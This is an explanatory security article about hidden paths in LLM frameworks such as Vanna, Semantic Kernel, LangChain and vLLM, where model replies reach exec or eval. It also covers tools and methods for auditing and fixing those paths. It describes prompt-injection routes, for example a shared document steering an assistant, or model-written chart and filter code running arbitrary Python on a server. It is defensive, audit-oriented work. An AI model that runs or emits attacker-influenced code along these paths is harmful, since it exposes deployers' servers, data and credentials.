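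The developers' intentions also affect who could have warned anyone. Vanna and Evaporate run generated programs by design, so their developers knew about it. vLLM's call to `eval` was a fallback for values in an unexpected format. Semantic Kernel's developers knew that a filter could run code, since they wrote a blocklist to prevent it, but they may have expected a developer or user to write the filter, not a model.

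### Why developers miss the path

The explanations below are inferred from the cases. Vanna's source code shows where its developers call `exec`, but not how many users knew about it, and a survey would be better evidence of that. The cases are also a biased sample, since a path that everyone had noticed would probably not have become a CVE. Harang, who helped test dozens of systems at NVIDIA, offers more direct evidence. His list of problems seen in practice includes code execution through `eval` and, separately, "incorrect or undocumented trust boundaries", but he gives no counts for either.

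One likely reason the path goes unnoticed is that developers and reviewers look for dangers they already know. JFrog's researchers expected a flaw in Vanna's database queries and found one in its charts. ChuanhuChatGPT's developers checked what users typed but not what the model replied. Microsoft's documentation page *Vector search using Semantic Kernel Vector Store connectors (Preview)* recommends filters partly for access control, because a filter can exclude records that a user should not see. A developer who reads this will probably think of a filter as a safeguard and be less likely to ask whether it could let an attacker in.

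Because of defaults, developers can easily adopt the path without deciding to. Vanna drew a chart after each successful query unless someone turned charts off. In Semantic Kernel, developers got the risky filter unless they wrote their own. When Microsoft announced the new search system in June 2025, it emphasised how little code developers would now need. A single call could create a search function from a collection of records. The announcement's complete example puts two documents in the in-memory store, creates a search function for them and passes that function to the kernel, the part of the framework that offers functions to the model. The example has no parameter like the hotel finder's city, so it may not have been exploitable as written, but adding one is an obvious next step. Microsoft did not discuss security in the announcement.

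Developers can also miss the call because it is far from the code they write. Evaporate's `exec` is several functions below the one that a developer calls. LangChain's repaired calculator contained no obvious call to `eval`, because the call was inside NumExpr, a different project. Even careful developers can miss such calls, because people install a framework so that they don't have to read or write the code that connects a model to other software. Microsoft points out that this convenience brings a risk, since one mistake in how a popular framework handles model output can affect every application built on it.

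### Warnings in the wrong place

Library authors often left some written notice. In Evaporate, it was a source code comment next to the call to `exec`, where only someone who had already found the call would see it.

Semantic Kernel's case is less clear-cut. Microsoft's guide to vector search explains that the framework normally translates a filter into the query language of the developer's chosen database. The only exception is the in-memory store, "which does execute the filter directly". This description is accurate, and Microsoft introduces it as important to understand, but it is half a sentence in a long page, and the next paragraph is about which kinds of filter each database supports. Readers have to work out for themselves that "execute" means running Python, and that the text of the filter may come partly from a model.

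A developer who had chosen the in-memory store might have gone straight to its own page, Microsoft's *Using the In-Memory connector (Preview)*. That page prominently warns that the feature is a preview and may change before release, but it does not mention that filters run as code.

A clearer warning may exist. Intelligibberish's *Two Critical Flaws in Microsoft's AI SDK*, an article on a small website, quotes Microsoft's documentation as advising that "filters should not be set by untrusted sources, including by LLM inputs." This sentence is not in the vector search guide, the page on the in-memory store, the June 2025 announcement or the March 2026 advisory. The article also calls the framework's original blocklist an allowlist, so it isn't reliable enough to confirm that Microsoft gave this warning.

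Even if the quotation is genuine, following the advice would not have protected the hotel finder. Its developer defined a search function with a city as its parameter, and Semantic Kernel's default code then built a filter from the value the model supplied. The library, not the developer, did what the advice warns against.

### Consumer Reports and the fix that moved the code

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, published an unusually detailed account of this kind of confusion on 30 April 2024. It was building a prototype that answered questions from its product ratings, such as which lightweight snowblower had the highest overall score. These questions have one right answer, so an approximate reply from a model would not be good enough. The team tried LangChain's Pandas DataFrame Agent, which has a model write Python to search a table, and asked the security firm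 Include Security whether that was safe.

The reviewers began with a description of the system's architecture but no source code. Learning that one component ran generated code made them suspicious, so they searched public vulnerability databases for that component. The first page of results showed nothing relevant. A busier team could easily have stopped there and concluded that the component had no known problems.

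Later, when the reviewers could read the source code, they found a record after all, CVE-2023-39659. The recommended fix was to upgrade to LangChain 0.0.325 or later. The reviewers kept reading to find out how anyone could have patched a component whose whole purpose was to run generated Python.

The component relied on a LangChain tool that splits the model's program in two. For the snowblower question, the program might be:

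```python
blowers = ratings[ratings["type"] == "lightweight snowblower"]
blowers.loc[blowers["overall"].idxmax(), "model"]
```

The tool passes every line except the last to `exec` and the last to `eval`, presumably because `eval` returns a value to use as the answer. In this example, the first line selects the lightweight snowblowers and the second finds the name of the one with the highest score.

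Before either call, the tool runs the program through a function whose name refers to sanitising. The function removes spaces and the word "python" from the start of the text, and the backtick marks around it. Models often wrap code in these marks, and Python would reject the program if the tool left them in. The function doesn't change what the program does, although Include Security, quoted by Consumer Reports, said such a function "should be doing something to reduce risk". The name could mislead a reviewer, as with Vanna's similarly named function.

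The reviewers next read the project's history and found it hard to follow, because the one CVE seemed to cover problems in at least five components, including the calculator, the chain that wrote database queries, and agents for several kinds of data. Developers had proposed running the generated code in a container, in WebAssembly (a restricted format for running programs) or in a cut-down version of Python. In three discussions, activity stopped and an automated assistant then closed the thread. Include Security considers this a wider problem, because many open-source projects use such assistants to tidy their issue lists, and difficult security fixes are the most likely to stall.

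The change that the CVE record treated as the fix was titled as a deprecation of the affected components, but it moved them to the experimental part of the project with the dangerous calls intact. Snyk's vulnerability database gave much the same upgrade advice as the national database. Include Security found that Snyk's published demonstration of the flaw still worked against the latest LangChain code.

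The record was correct about the main LangChain package, which no longer contained the component after an upgrade, but Consumer Reports needed to know about the component itself. LangChain had announced that it was moving risky components to a separate package. A developer whose program stopped working after the upgrade would naturally look for the component's new location and install it from there. The dangerous code would then be back under a different package name, and a scanner that checks for known flaws by package name and version might not connect it with the old CVE.

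The engineers decided to involve security experts early, because concerns had come up in the architecture review while there was still time to change the design, and to check for themselves whether future patches work. Both lessons are sensible, but few small teams can pay a specialist to read the history of a dependency. This is also only one case, and the reviewers were experienced, had the source code and had good reason to be suspicious. They still needed several steps to establish that a flaw listed as fixed was open, so it would be unrealistic to expect most developers to have discovered it.

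### Why users miss it

Someone who uses a finished application has even less evidence that a feature runs generated code. Vanna's generated charts looked the same as charts drawn by fixed code, and nothing in PandasAI's answers showed that a program had produced them. A feature's name usually describes the result, which is what most people want to know.

Approval requests could help, but many of these features don't make any, and the requests that do appear can leave out the important part. Claude for Excel originally asked permission to add a visualisation but didn't show the formula that would contact another server. Frequent requests also lose their value, because a manager who has to approve a Python program for every chart will soon approve them all without looking. Many managers couldn't judge the program anyway.

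Another option is to display the code, which ChatGPT lets users open. Anyone who opens it can see that the feature runs code, and this helps people who know Python catch mistakes. But Harang describes a drawback, using the example of a tool that used text and plots to answer questions about a table, apparently the one in which NVIDIA found the PandasAI flaw. The tool also showed users the model's intermediate results, including the results of its own checks. An attacker could use these to see which part of an attempt had failed and improve it. Harang therefore advises developers to keep intermediate results and error messages to a minimum.

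A developer can avoid most of this conflict. A developer can use a fixed notice beside the feature to tell users that it runs code, and the notice would reveal nothing about a particular request. A developer can also show the final program without the output of the filters that examined it. Secrecy is in any case a weak defence for an open-source library, because an attacker can install a copy and study it in private.

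### "It is supposed to run code"

Some maintainers would reject much of this criticism. They can argue that running generated code isn't a vulnerability when it is a feature's documented purpose, as LlamaIndex did when it excluded Evaporate from CVEs. They can also argue that a person typing questions into a notebook can already run any Python they like, so tricking the library into running Python gives them nothing new.

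The argument is sound for a single trusted user who works with trusted data on their own machine. An analyst who uses PandasAI on a table she made herself has no attacker to worry about. Forcing her to install a sandbox would take time and protect her mainly from accidents. A critical CVE rating for this situation would be misleading, and maintainers have reason to resent reports that don't account for this kind of use.

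The argument assumes that the user already has the permissions the generated code will use. That stops being true when the application serves other people. The analyst's colleagues may be entitled to ask questions about sales without being entitled to run programs on the server that holds the sales data. If she puts PandasAI behind a web page, everyone who can open the page gains some chance of running such programs, even though the library's code has not changed.

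The argument also fails when the data comes from outside, even if the analyst is the only user. Harang defines an attacker as "anyone who can get their content into an LLM prompt". In an example from his talk, the attacker only had to share a malicious Google document with a victim, who didn't notice. An assistant that searched the victim's documents then found it and used its contents. The result was a corrupted answer, but if the assistant had also run generated Python, the same document could have influenced the program. A feature like Evaporate is meant to read large collections of documents, so probably few of its users have vetted all the data themselves.

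Accidents are a smaller exception, and they affect even the trusted analyst. Harang notes that even an unlikely output will eventually occur if the model runs often enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that one generated program in 10,000 damages a file. An analyst who asks 10 questions on each of 250 working days runs 2,500 programs a year and has about a 22% chance of at least one accident. A company whose staff ask 200 questions a day runs 50,000 programs and should expect about five accidents a year. People also make destructive mistakes in their own code, but they usually know they are running it and may have made a backup.

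The word "documented" covers different kinds of disclosure. PandasAI's current security page begins by stating that the library runs generated Python, and a developer who ignores that has little reason to complain. A comment beside the call to `exec` isn't documentation in the same sense. Both reach only the developer, who may not tell the people who use the finished application.

Harang accepts that some applications will run generated code, and advises, "If you must offer RCE-as-a-service, sandbox it properly" (RCE stands for remote code execution). For the data-analysis tool, he recommended blocking its release in the short term and using a short-lived sandbox with no outside network connection in the longer term.

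### Library authors and deployers

Library authors and deployers share responsibility because each knows something the other doesn't. A library's author knows, or can find out, where it runs text from a model. The deployer, who builds an application on the library and makes it available, knows who will use it, what data it will read and what the server can reach. Vanna's author could not know whether a company would open it to customers, and the company could not protect its server from a chart program it didn't know about.

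Authors should therefore disclose the path prominently and choose the default. The default matters most because authors can change it once for everybody, while a warning works only if each deployer reads it and acts on it. If the library can do the job without running code, as Semantic Kernel could when it compared two city names, no deployer needs the path and the author should remove it.

LangChain provides a good example of disclosure in another part of its library, the function that loads saved components from a file. A saved component may look like plain settings, but loading it creates Python objects, and creating an object can run code. LangChain explains this in a "Threat model" section of the reference page, which also lists what a malicious file could cause, such as network calls or access to files. It advises developers to treat the contents as "executable configuration rather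 than plain text" and not to load files from untrusted sources. The deployer still has to follow the advice, but has enough information to do so. If the pages for Evaporate and Semantic Kernel's in-memory store had both included a section like this, the path would not have been hidden.

Deployers then have to restrict what the application can do by deciding which account it runs under, whether generated code runs in a sandbox and who can log in. Harang recommends designing every component that receives model output as if it were directly exposed to the internet. This follows from his definition of an attacker and applies even to an internal chart tool, because text from the internet can reach the tool through the model.

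Some fixes also require the deployer to turn them on. Microsoft's researchers found that Semantic Kernel accidentally offered the model a download helper, and that a matching upload function accepted any file path on the agent's machine. An attacker could have used the upload function to copy private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox. The framework now has protections for uploads, but Microsoft describes them as opt-in. Deployers who upgrade without turning them on may wrongly assume they are protected.

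Deployers also have to check whether anyone used the flaw before they patched it, because upgrading doesn't show this. For Semantic Kernel, Microsoft advises them to work out when they first installed a vulnerable version and when they replaced it, then search the machine's logs for that period. Suspicious signs include the agent starting other programs or making unexpected outside connections. If they find any, they should treat the whole machine as compromised and replace every password and key the agent could have read. Because Microsoft's March 2026 advisory did not mention language models, a team with a hotel finder may not have started this search until the fuller account appeared in May.

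## How to audit a library for hidden execution paths

A feature's name and main page may not indicate that it runs code, so an audit starts with the operations that can run text as code. Before a company puts a chart library on its server, for example, its developers can search the source code for those operations, trace each one back to the functions that users call, and then run the library with a stand-in for the model to check what they found. Researchers have automated parts of this work since 2023, and their results give some idea of how much each step finds and misses.

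### Listing the sinks

For a Python library, the list of sinks should cover at least these operations:

| Operation | What to search for | What the model's text could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | `exec`, `eval`, and maths libraries that call them | Run as Python |
| Table expressions | The `eval` and `query` functions in pandas | Call functions from inside a calculation |
| Templates | Code that builds a template from a string | Call functions from inside the template |
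| Loading saved objects | `pickle`, and functions that load saved components | Create objects, which can run code |
| Database queries | Functions that execute SQL | Read or change whatever the account can |
| System commands | `subprocess`, `os.system` | Start other programs |
| Raw HTML | Disabled sanitisers, functions that insert HTML | Run script in the reader's browser |

Templates are easy to overlook. A template library such as Jinja fills gaps in a prepared text. A model's reply is normally harmless when it fills a gap, but it can run code when it becomes the template itself, because templates have a small programming language. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found this flaw in a widely used agent. Database queries also belong on the list, even though they don't run Python. *Prompt to SQL Injections in LLM Integrated Web Applications* reports SQL injection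 flaws in five real applications.

An audit that searches for only a few functions misses many flaws. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested LLMSmith, an earlier search tool, it missed 25 flaws. They attributed 16 of those misses to its search list, which contained only `exec`, `eval` and `subprocess.run`.

A plain text search for these names also returns many harmless lines. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, for example, `model.eval()` only switches a model from training to normal use. The search also misses calls inside other packages. Searching LangChain's repaired calculator for `eval` would have found nothing, because the call was in NumExpr. The list therefore has to include functions in other packages that interpret text, and an auditor can only identify them by reading those packages too.

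### Tracing Vanna's chart feature from exec back to ask

Vanna's old chart feature is a good worked example because the path is short and the source code is public. A search for `exec` finds a call in `get_plotly_figure`, which runs whatever text its caller passes in. A search for `get_plotly_figure` then leads to `ask`.

The auditor now has a chain of calls from `ask` to `get_plotly_figure` to `exec`. This shows that asking a question can run some program, but not who wrote the program. It could be a fixed script that Vanna's developer supplied. To find out, the auditor has to follow the text itself back through `ask`, which calls four functions in order:

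```
ask
  generate_sql            the model writes a database query
  run_sql                 the database returns a table
  generate_plotly_code    the model writes a program
  get_plotly_figure       exec runs that program
```

The program enters at the third step and runs at the fourth, and `ask` passes it from one to the other. A reviewer who read each function alone could reasonably approve both, because `generate_plotly_code` only returns text and `get_plotly_figure` only runs text that its caller presumably trusts.

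Next, the auditor reads all the code that handles the text before it is executed. Here that includes `_sanitize_plotly_code`, which does not make the program safe, despite its name. The auditor also notes that the path requires a valid query and the default `visualize` setting to run.

Finally, the auditor checks who can influence the model's second reply. The person asking the question can, because the prompt contains both their question and the SQL query. The audit report could then state that, by default, a typed question can determine what Python program runs in the application's own process. This is more informative than "uses `exec`" because a company can use it to decide whether to offer the feature to customers.

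### LLMSmith: searching backwards across files

Tracing by hand works for Vanna, but LangChain had more than 1,600 Python files when Tong Liu and his colleagues examined it. Their tool, LLMSmith, automates the search for call chains, and *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

LLMSmith starts from a sink such as `exec` and searches the library for files that mention it. It builds a call graph (a map of which functions call which others) for those files only. It finds the function that calls `exec`, then searches for that function in the same way. It repeats this until it reaches a function meant for users or runs out of callers, and then joins the calls into one chain.

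Working backwards from the sinks saves a lot of time, because most of a large library never leads to one. PyCG, a general tool for building call graphs, maps the whole library, and it had produced no result for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours. LLMSmith, which works backwards, extracted its chains from 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds.

Some calls don't appear in the code by name. In LangChain, a function that sets up an agent for tables returns an object that later runs the agent's Python tool automatically. No line in the setup function calls the method that contains `exec`, so a simple search would miss the connection. LLMSmith has rules for these implicit calls. When a class can trigger one of its methods automatically, LLMSmith looks for places where the library creates an object of that class or a related one, and continues from there. The rules handled six of the eight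 implicit calls in the final study.

Finally, a person has to check whether outside text can reach the sink in each chain, as in the step from `ask` to the model's second reply, because LLMSmith follows calls but not data. Liu, Deng and colleagues judged that tracing data automatically would be slow and complex in such large libraries, and that a search would leave few enough chains to check by hand.

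The project found more vulnerabilities as it covered more frameworks. The first version of the paper, from 2023, reported 13 vulnerabilities in 6 frameworks. *LLM4Shell*, which Liu and Li presented at Black Hat Asia in 2024, reported 15 vulnerabilities in 8 frameworks, from 44 chains, 37 of which could run code. The final paper, presented at the CCS security conference that October, reported 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, from 51 chains, 44 of which could run code. There are more chains than vulnerabilities because several chains can start from the same user function or end in the same flaw. Framework developers had confirmed 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities, and 13 had CVEs.

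The final paper gives a false-alarm rate of 2.0% (one chain out of 51) for chains that LLMSmith built incorrectly, and 13.7% (seven chains) if the rate includes every chain that could not run arbitrary code. Some of those seven ended in a sink whose input was fixed, and others belonged to Auto-GPT, an agent that ran its generated Python in a Docker container. The Auto-GPT chains are hardly false alarms in a search for hidden execution paths, because the code still runs, and a company would want to know that before it relied on the container.

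Most of the chains were short. The average length was two to six calls, depending on the framework, and the average chain passed through fewer than three files. The longest had 12 calls, but a patient developer could follow many of the chains without special tools.

### AgentFuzz: making the application reach the sink

A chain in the source code shows that a call is possible, but a check along the way may block it. AgentFuzz, a tool that Liu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, tests this by running the application with many varied inputs and monitoring the results, a technique called fuzzing.

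AgentFuzz first searches backwards from each sink, much as LLMSmith does. It then gives a language model the names of the classes and functions along the chain and prompts it to write an ordinary request that should activate them. For a chain that runs through a calculator, this might be a request to work out a sum. AgentFuzz sends the request, records how close the application came to the sink, and rewrites the request if it didn't get there. It reports a flaw only if a test value reaches the sink.

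The test of AgentFuzz covered 20 open-source applications with web interfaces and more than 1,000 GitHub stars each, which together contained 828 calls to sinks. AgentFuzz reported 34 flaws across 14 applications, and all 34 flaws were real. The test took about three and a half hours of processor time per application and at most $6.90 in model fees, so cost is no obstacle. However, someone first has to set up each application and connect it to the fuzzer.

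On the same applications, LLMSmith produced 10 correct reports and 332 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 97%, compared with 13.7% in its own paper. The main causes were sinks that users couldn't influence, calls it linked only because two functions had the same name, and checks it didn't recognise. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because LLMSmith's method includes a manual check that would have removed most of the false reports. An auditor would still have to read about 17 reports per application, which is tedious but feasible.

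Liu, Zhang and colleagues also looked for flaws that AgentFuzz had missed by reading the code for a random 83 of the calls it had passed as safe. Users couldn't influence the sink in 78 cases, and strict checks protected it in four. The remaining call was a real flaw, in which the application stored text from one message and ran it during the next. If the sample is representative, AgentFuzz missed about 10 flaws across all 20 applications, but an estimate based on a single case could easily be several times too high or too low. *ChainFuzzer*, a tool from March 2026, addresses a related gap by testing for "workflow-level" flaws, which involve several tools in sequence.

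A clean result from AgentFuzz can also mislead. The results list no flaws for Vanna or PandasAI, two of the 20 applications tested, although both still ran generated Python. The paper counts only previously unknown flaws, which may explain the omission, since a later test found that AgentFuzz does detect Vanna's chart flaw.

### TaintP2X: following the model's reply

Taint analysis automates what the auditor did by hand in `ask`. It marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches a sink. An ordinary analyser tends to lose track of the data at a model call, because the reply isn't a copy of anything in the prompt. Cheng (2026) addresses this by classifying the placeholders in prompt templates by whether the text inserted there carries over into the reply. Ignoring placeholders whose text doesn't carry over reduced the code that a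 backward trace had to cover by an average of 15% in files with such placeholders.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach and treats the model's reply as the source. It lists 97 functions that return text from a model and 236 sinks. Since many developers wrap these functions in their own, it uses a language model to find the wrappers from the surrounding code. Pysa, an existing taint analyser for Python, then looks for routes from source to sink. Finally, the language model is used to discard routes where the prompt is fixed text that no user can influence, or where a check makes the reply safe.

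He, Wang and colleagues compared the three tools on 35 known flaws. Grouped by type, the results in their paper are:

| Type of flaw | Known flaws | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code or commands | 22 | 17 | 3 | 18 |
| Database queries | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Reading or writing files | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Requests to other servers | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 35 | 17 | 7 | 27 |

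TaintP2X found the most flaws, but its lead comes almost entirely from types that LLMSmith doesn't look for. The two found nearly the same number of code-execution flaws. The researchers could run AgentFuzz on only 12 of the 35 cases, and it found seven of those, so its total understates how well it did. The set also favours LLMSmith and AgentFuzz a little, since about half of the flaws came from those two projects.

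All three tools found Vanna's chart flaw, but they missed different flaws elsewhere. TaintP2X found the NumExpr flaw in LangChain's calculator, which LLMSmith missed, but not the flaw in LangChain's table agent, which LLMSmith found and Consumer Reports later had trouble tracking down. Together, the three tools found 21 of the 22 code-execution flaws, so using more than one is worthwhile.

The researchers then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 GitHub projects that call a model and also contain a sink. It reported 101 routes in 75 of the projects (about 1.6%), and 74 of those routes ended in running code or commands. One route was in AnyNode, an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI. Users describe a processing step in words, and the add-on runs Python that a model has written for it. A blocklist meant to make the code safe left out some of Python's functions for writing files.

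The number of real flaws among the 101 is less clear. The paper's breakdown of the same run lists 78 correct reports and 36 false ones, which is a total of 114 rather than 101, with nearly a third of them false. The language model's filtering cut Pysa's false reports from 168 to 36. Correct reports also fell, from 95 to 78, although the paper lists only four real flaws as wrongly discarded. The researchers sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by the time of publication.

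TaintP2X works only on Python, and it can fail to trace data when a program chooses which function to call or which module to import at runtime. It also discards fixed prompts, which is sensible when looking for attackers, so it won't report a feature that could damage files by accident.

JFrog sells a code scanner that also looks for dangerous uses of text. It may suit a company that wants a supported product, but JFrog has a commercial interest in recommending it, and none of the three research papers tested it.

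### Code review by language models

A team can also ask a language model to read the whole library and report anything dangerous. On 30 November 2026, the developers of Zeek, an open-source network monitor, published an unusually frank account of such a review. Zeek is written in C++ and isn't built on a language model, so the account is of little help in finding hidden execution paths, but it is good evidence of how much work these reviews create.

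*90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) describes an audit that began in April with early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The developers first pointed the model at one component at a time and specified which inputs were untrusted. Later, they wrote scripts that reviewed every component in parallel. The first full run produced 146 findings, and the model rated 68 high severity, 23 medium and 55 low. It rated none critical, the level Zeek uses for code execution. Many findings concerned rarely used functions or components that are off by default, and in others the model had misapplied the security policy, but a good share were real.

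Outside organisations then ran their own reviews. Trail of Bits reported 37 issues and later another 39, and Canada's Communications Security Establishment reported 42. At one point the team had 105 open security issues after removing duplicates. Different reviews found one flaw at least four times. Some serious flaws appeared in only one review, so a single clean review is weak evidence that a library is safe.

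Finding the flaws had become quick, but people still had to fix them. Many reports included a suggested patch, but the developers accepted only about half of these, almost always with changes. The others were too narrow, too restrictive or badly written. Automatic repair has also had mixed results in controlled tests. The team took three months to fix everything outsiders had reported. A company that is only choosing a library has less to do, since it can reject the library or turn off a feature instead of fixing the flaws.

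Zeek's developers had to tell the auditing model what to distrust, and an auditor of a chart library would have to do the same. If the instructions mention only what users type, the auditing model may treat replies from the library's language model as trusted internal data, as ChuanhuChatGPT's developers did. Someone also has to act on the findings, and vLLM's developers apparently didn't act on the early warning about `eval`.

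### Watching the library run

Reading code can leave an auditor unsure whether a path is real. Python can settle many of these doubts, because since version 3.8 it can report certain actions as they happen. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, the proposal that introduced this feature, calls the reports audit events. Python raises one when it compiles text into a program, runs such a program with `exec` or `eval`, imports a module or looks up a function while loading a saved object. An auditor can register a function, called a hook, that receives every event. This one looks for a harmless marker:

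```python
import sys

MARKER = "harmless_marker"

def watch(event, args):
    if event == "compile" and MARKER in str(args[0]):
        print("A model reply reached Python's compiler")

sys.addaudithook(watch)
```

The auditor then replaces the real model with a few lines of code that return fixed replies containing the marker. NVIDIA used a fixed reply to demonstrate the PandasAI flaw, but an audit needs only a harmless one, such as a program that just sets a variable called `harmless_marker` to 1. The test incurs no model fees and gives the same result every time, so a project can run it automatically before each release.

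For Vanna, the stand-in needs to return a valid SQL query on the first call and the one-line program on the second. If it returned the program both times, `ask` would stop at the database, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the library was safe. With the right replies, the hook prints its message, but the screen shows the table without a chart, which looks like an ordinary bug.

A message from the hook warrants a closer look but doesn't prove there is a flaw. The safe function `ast.literal_eval` also triggers a compile event, because it parses the text before checking it. The separate event for `exec` and `eval` shows whether Python then ran the result.

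The main weakness of such tests is that they detect only the execution paths they trigger. vLLM's parser called `eval` only on values whose type was missing or unfamiliar, so a test that booked a table for an integer number of guests would have missed the call. Fixed replies should therefore include cases such as a missing type or a block of content that the library doesn't recognise. Hooks have limits too, and those set from Python code cover only the current interpreter. EuroPython's *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (2019) notes that hooks set from C are faster and hard to bypass but require a custom build of Python. Python's *Audit events table* adds that alternative implementations of Python may raise different events. Python hooks also can't detect scripts that run in a browser.

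The same mechanism can reveal whether a feature starts other programs. Python raises a `subprocess.Popen` event that includes the program's name and arguments. A feature that looks up hotels should have no reason to trigger this event, so any occurrence during a test deserves an explanation.

Security software running outside Python can watch a live server for new processes. Microsoft has published searches that check 30 days of records for any of 21 programs started by a Semantic Kernel agent. Most of these programs are command shells and tools for downloading files or looking up accounts. The searches identify an agent by the words "semantic kernel" or similar in its location or command line. They might miss an agent in a folder called `hotel-finder`, so a company would need to adapt them to its own names. Watching for new processes also misses code that does its damage inside the application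 without starting another program, for example by reading a password file.

### Choosing a remedy

Once an audit confirms a path, the best remedy is usually to remove it. In an October 2025 article, NVIDIA advises developers to avoid `exec` and `eval` on model output altogether, and warns that an attacker may still reach a call buried deep in a library and protected by filters. Removal is easy when the feature never needed an interpreter, as with Semantic Kernel's hotel finder and vLLM's parser.

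If the feature must act on varied requests, NVIDIA's next choice is design A, in which the model's reply only selects from a fixed set of permitted functions. Vanna's developers could have built this design on their handwritten chart rules and added popular chart types over time.

Some features, such as a calculator or a filter that combines several conditions, need more freedom than a list of functions allows. NVIDIA's article doesn't discuss these cases, but Microsoft repaired Semantic Kernel by restricting the grammar the library accepts to comparisons, arithmetic and a few approved functions. For calculations, Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing `eval` with NumExpr. NumExpr is safer, but given its history, developers should use a current version. An evaluator that works through the parsed expression without calling `eval` is safer still.

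Isolation is for features that need to run whole programs, such as open-ended data analysis. It comes last because the code still runs and can still read the data it was given. The isolation has to come from outside Python. Dower writes that the many attempts to build a sandbox into standard Python have all failed. For example, a program must be able to compile text to import modules, and a hostile program can usually find an indirect way to use that ability.

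Researchers have disagreed somewhat about whether isolation is practical. In 2024, Liu and Li dismissed Docker as too time-consuming, and the LLMSmith paper argued that traditional sandboxes were too large for lightweight applications. Their suggestions included smaller sandboxes, cloud services and running the code in the user's browser. The objection is much weaker now that ChatGPT and Claude run generated code in containers for free accounts, although a small project still has to set up and maintain a sandbox or pay for one.

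Isolating the obvious tool may not be enough either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found agents that ran their code tool in a separate Docker container but left sinks outside it, such as in the code that parses the model's replies. vLLM's flaw was in that kind of code. A developer should therefore check that the sandbox covers every sink on the list.

If an execution path remains after these steps, the library should disable it by default and give the setting a name that makes clear what it does. In Vanna, an option called `run_generated_python`, off by default, would have been clearer to developers than `visualize`.

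Tool descriptions rarely warn of security risks. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines the descriptions of 1,856 tools that connect models to other software. About 65% stated only what the tool does, and just 7% included any security information. The paper proposes adding warnings so that the model avoids dangerous calls, which reduced successful attacks to 0.13% in its tests. These warnings are a useful extra layer, but they are still instructions in a prompt, so they can't replace fixing the code. Warning the developer who installs the tool is at least as important as warning the model.
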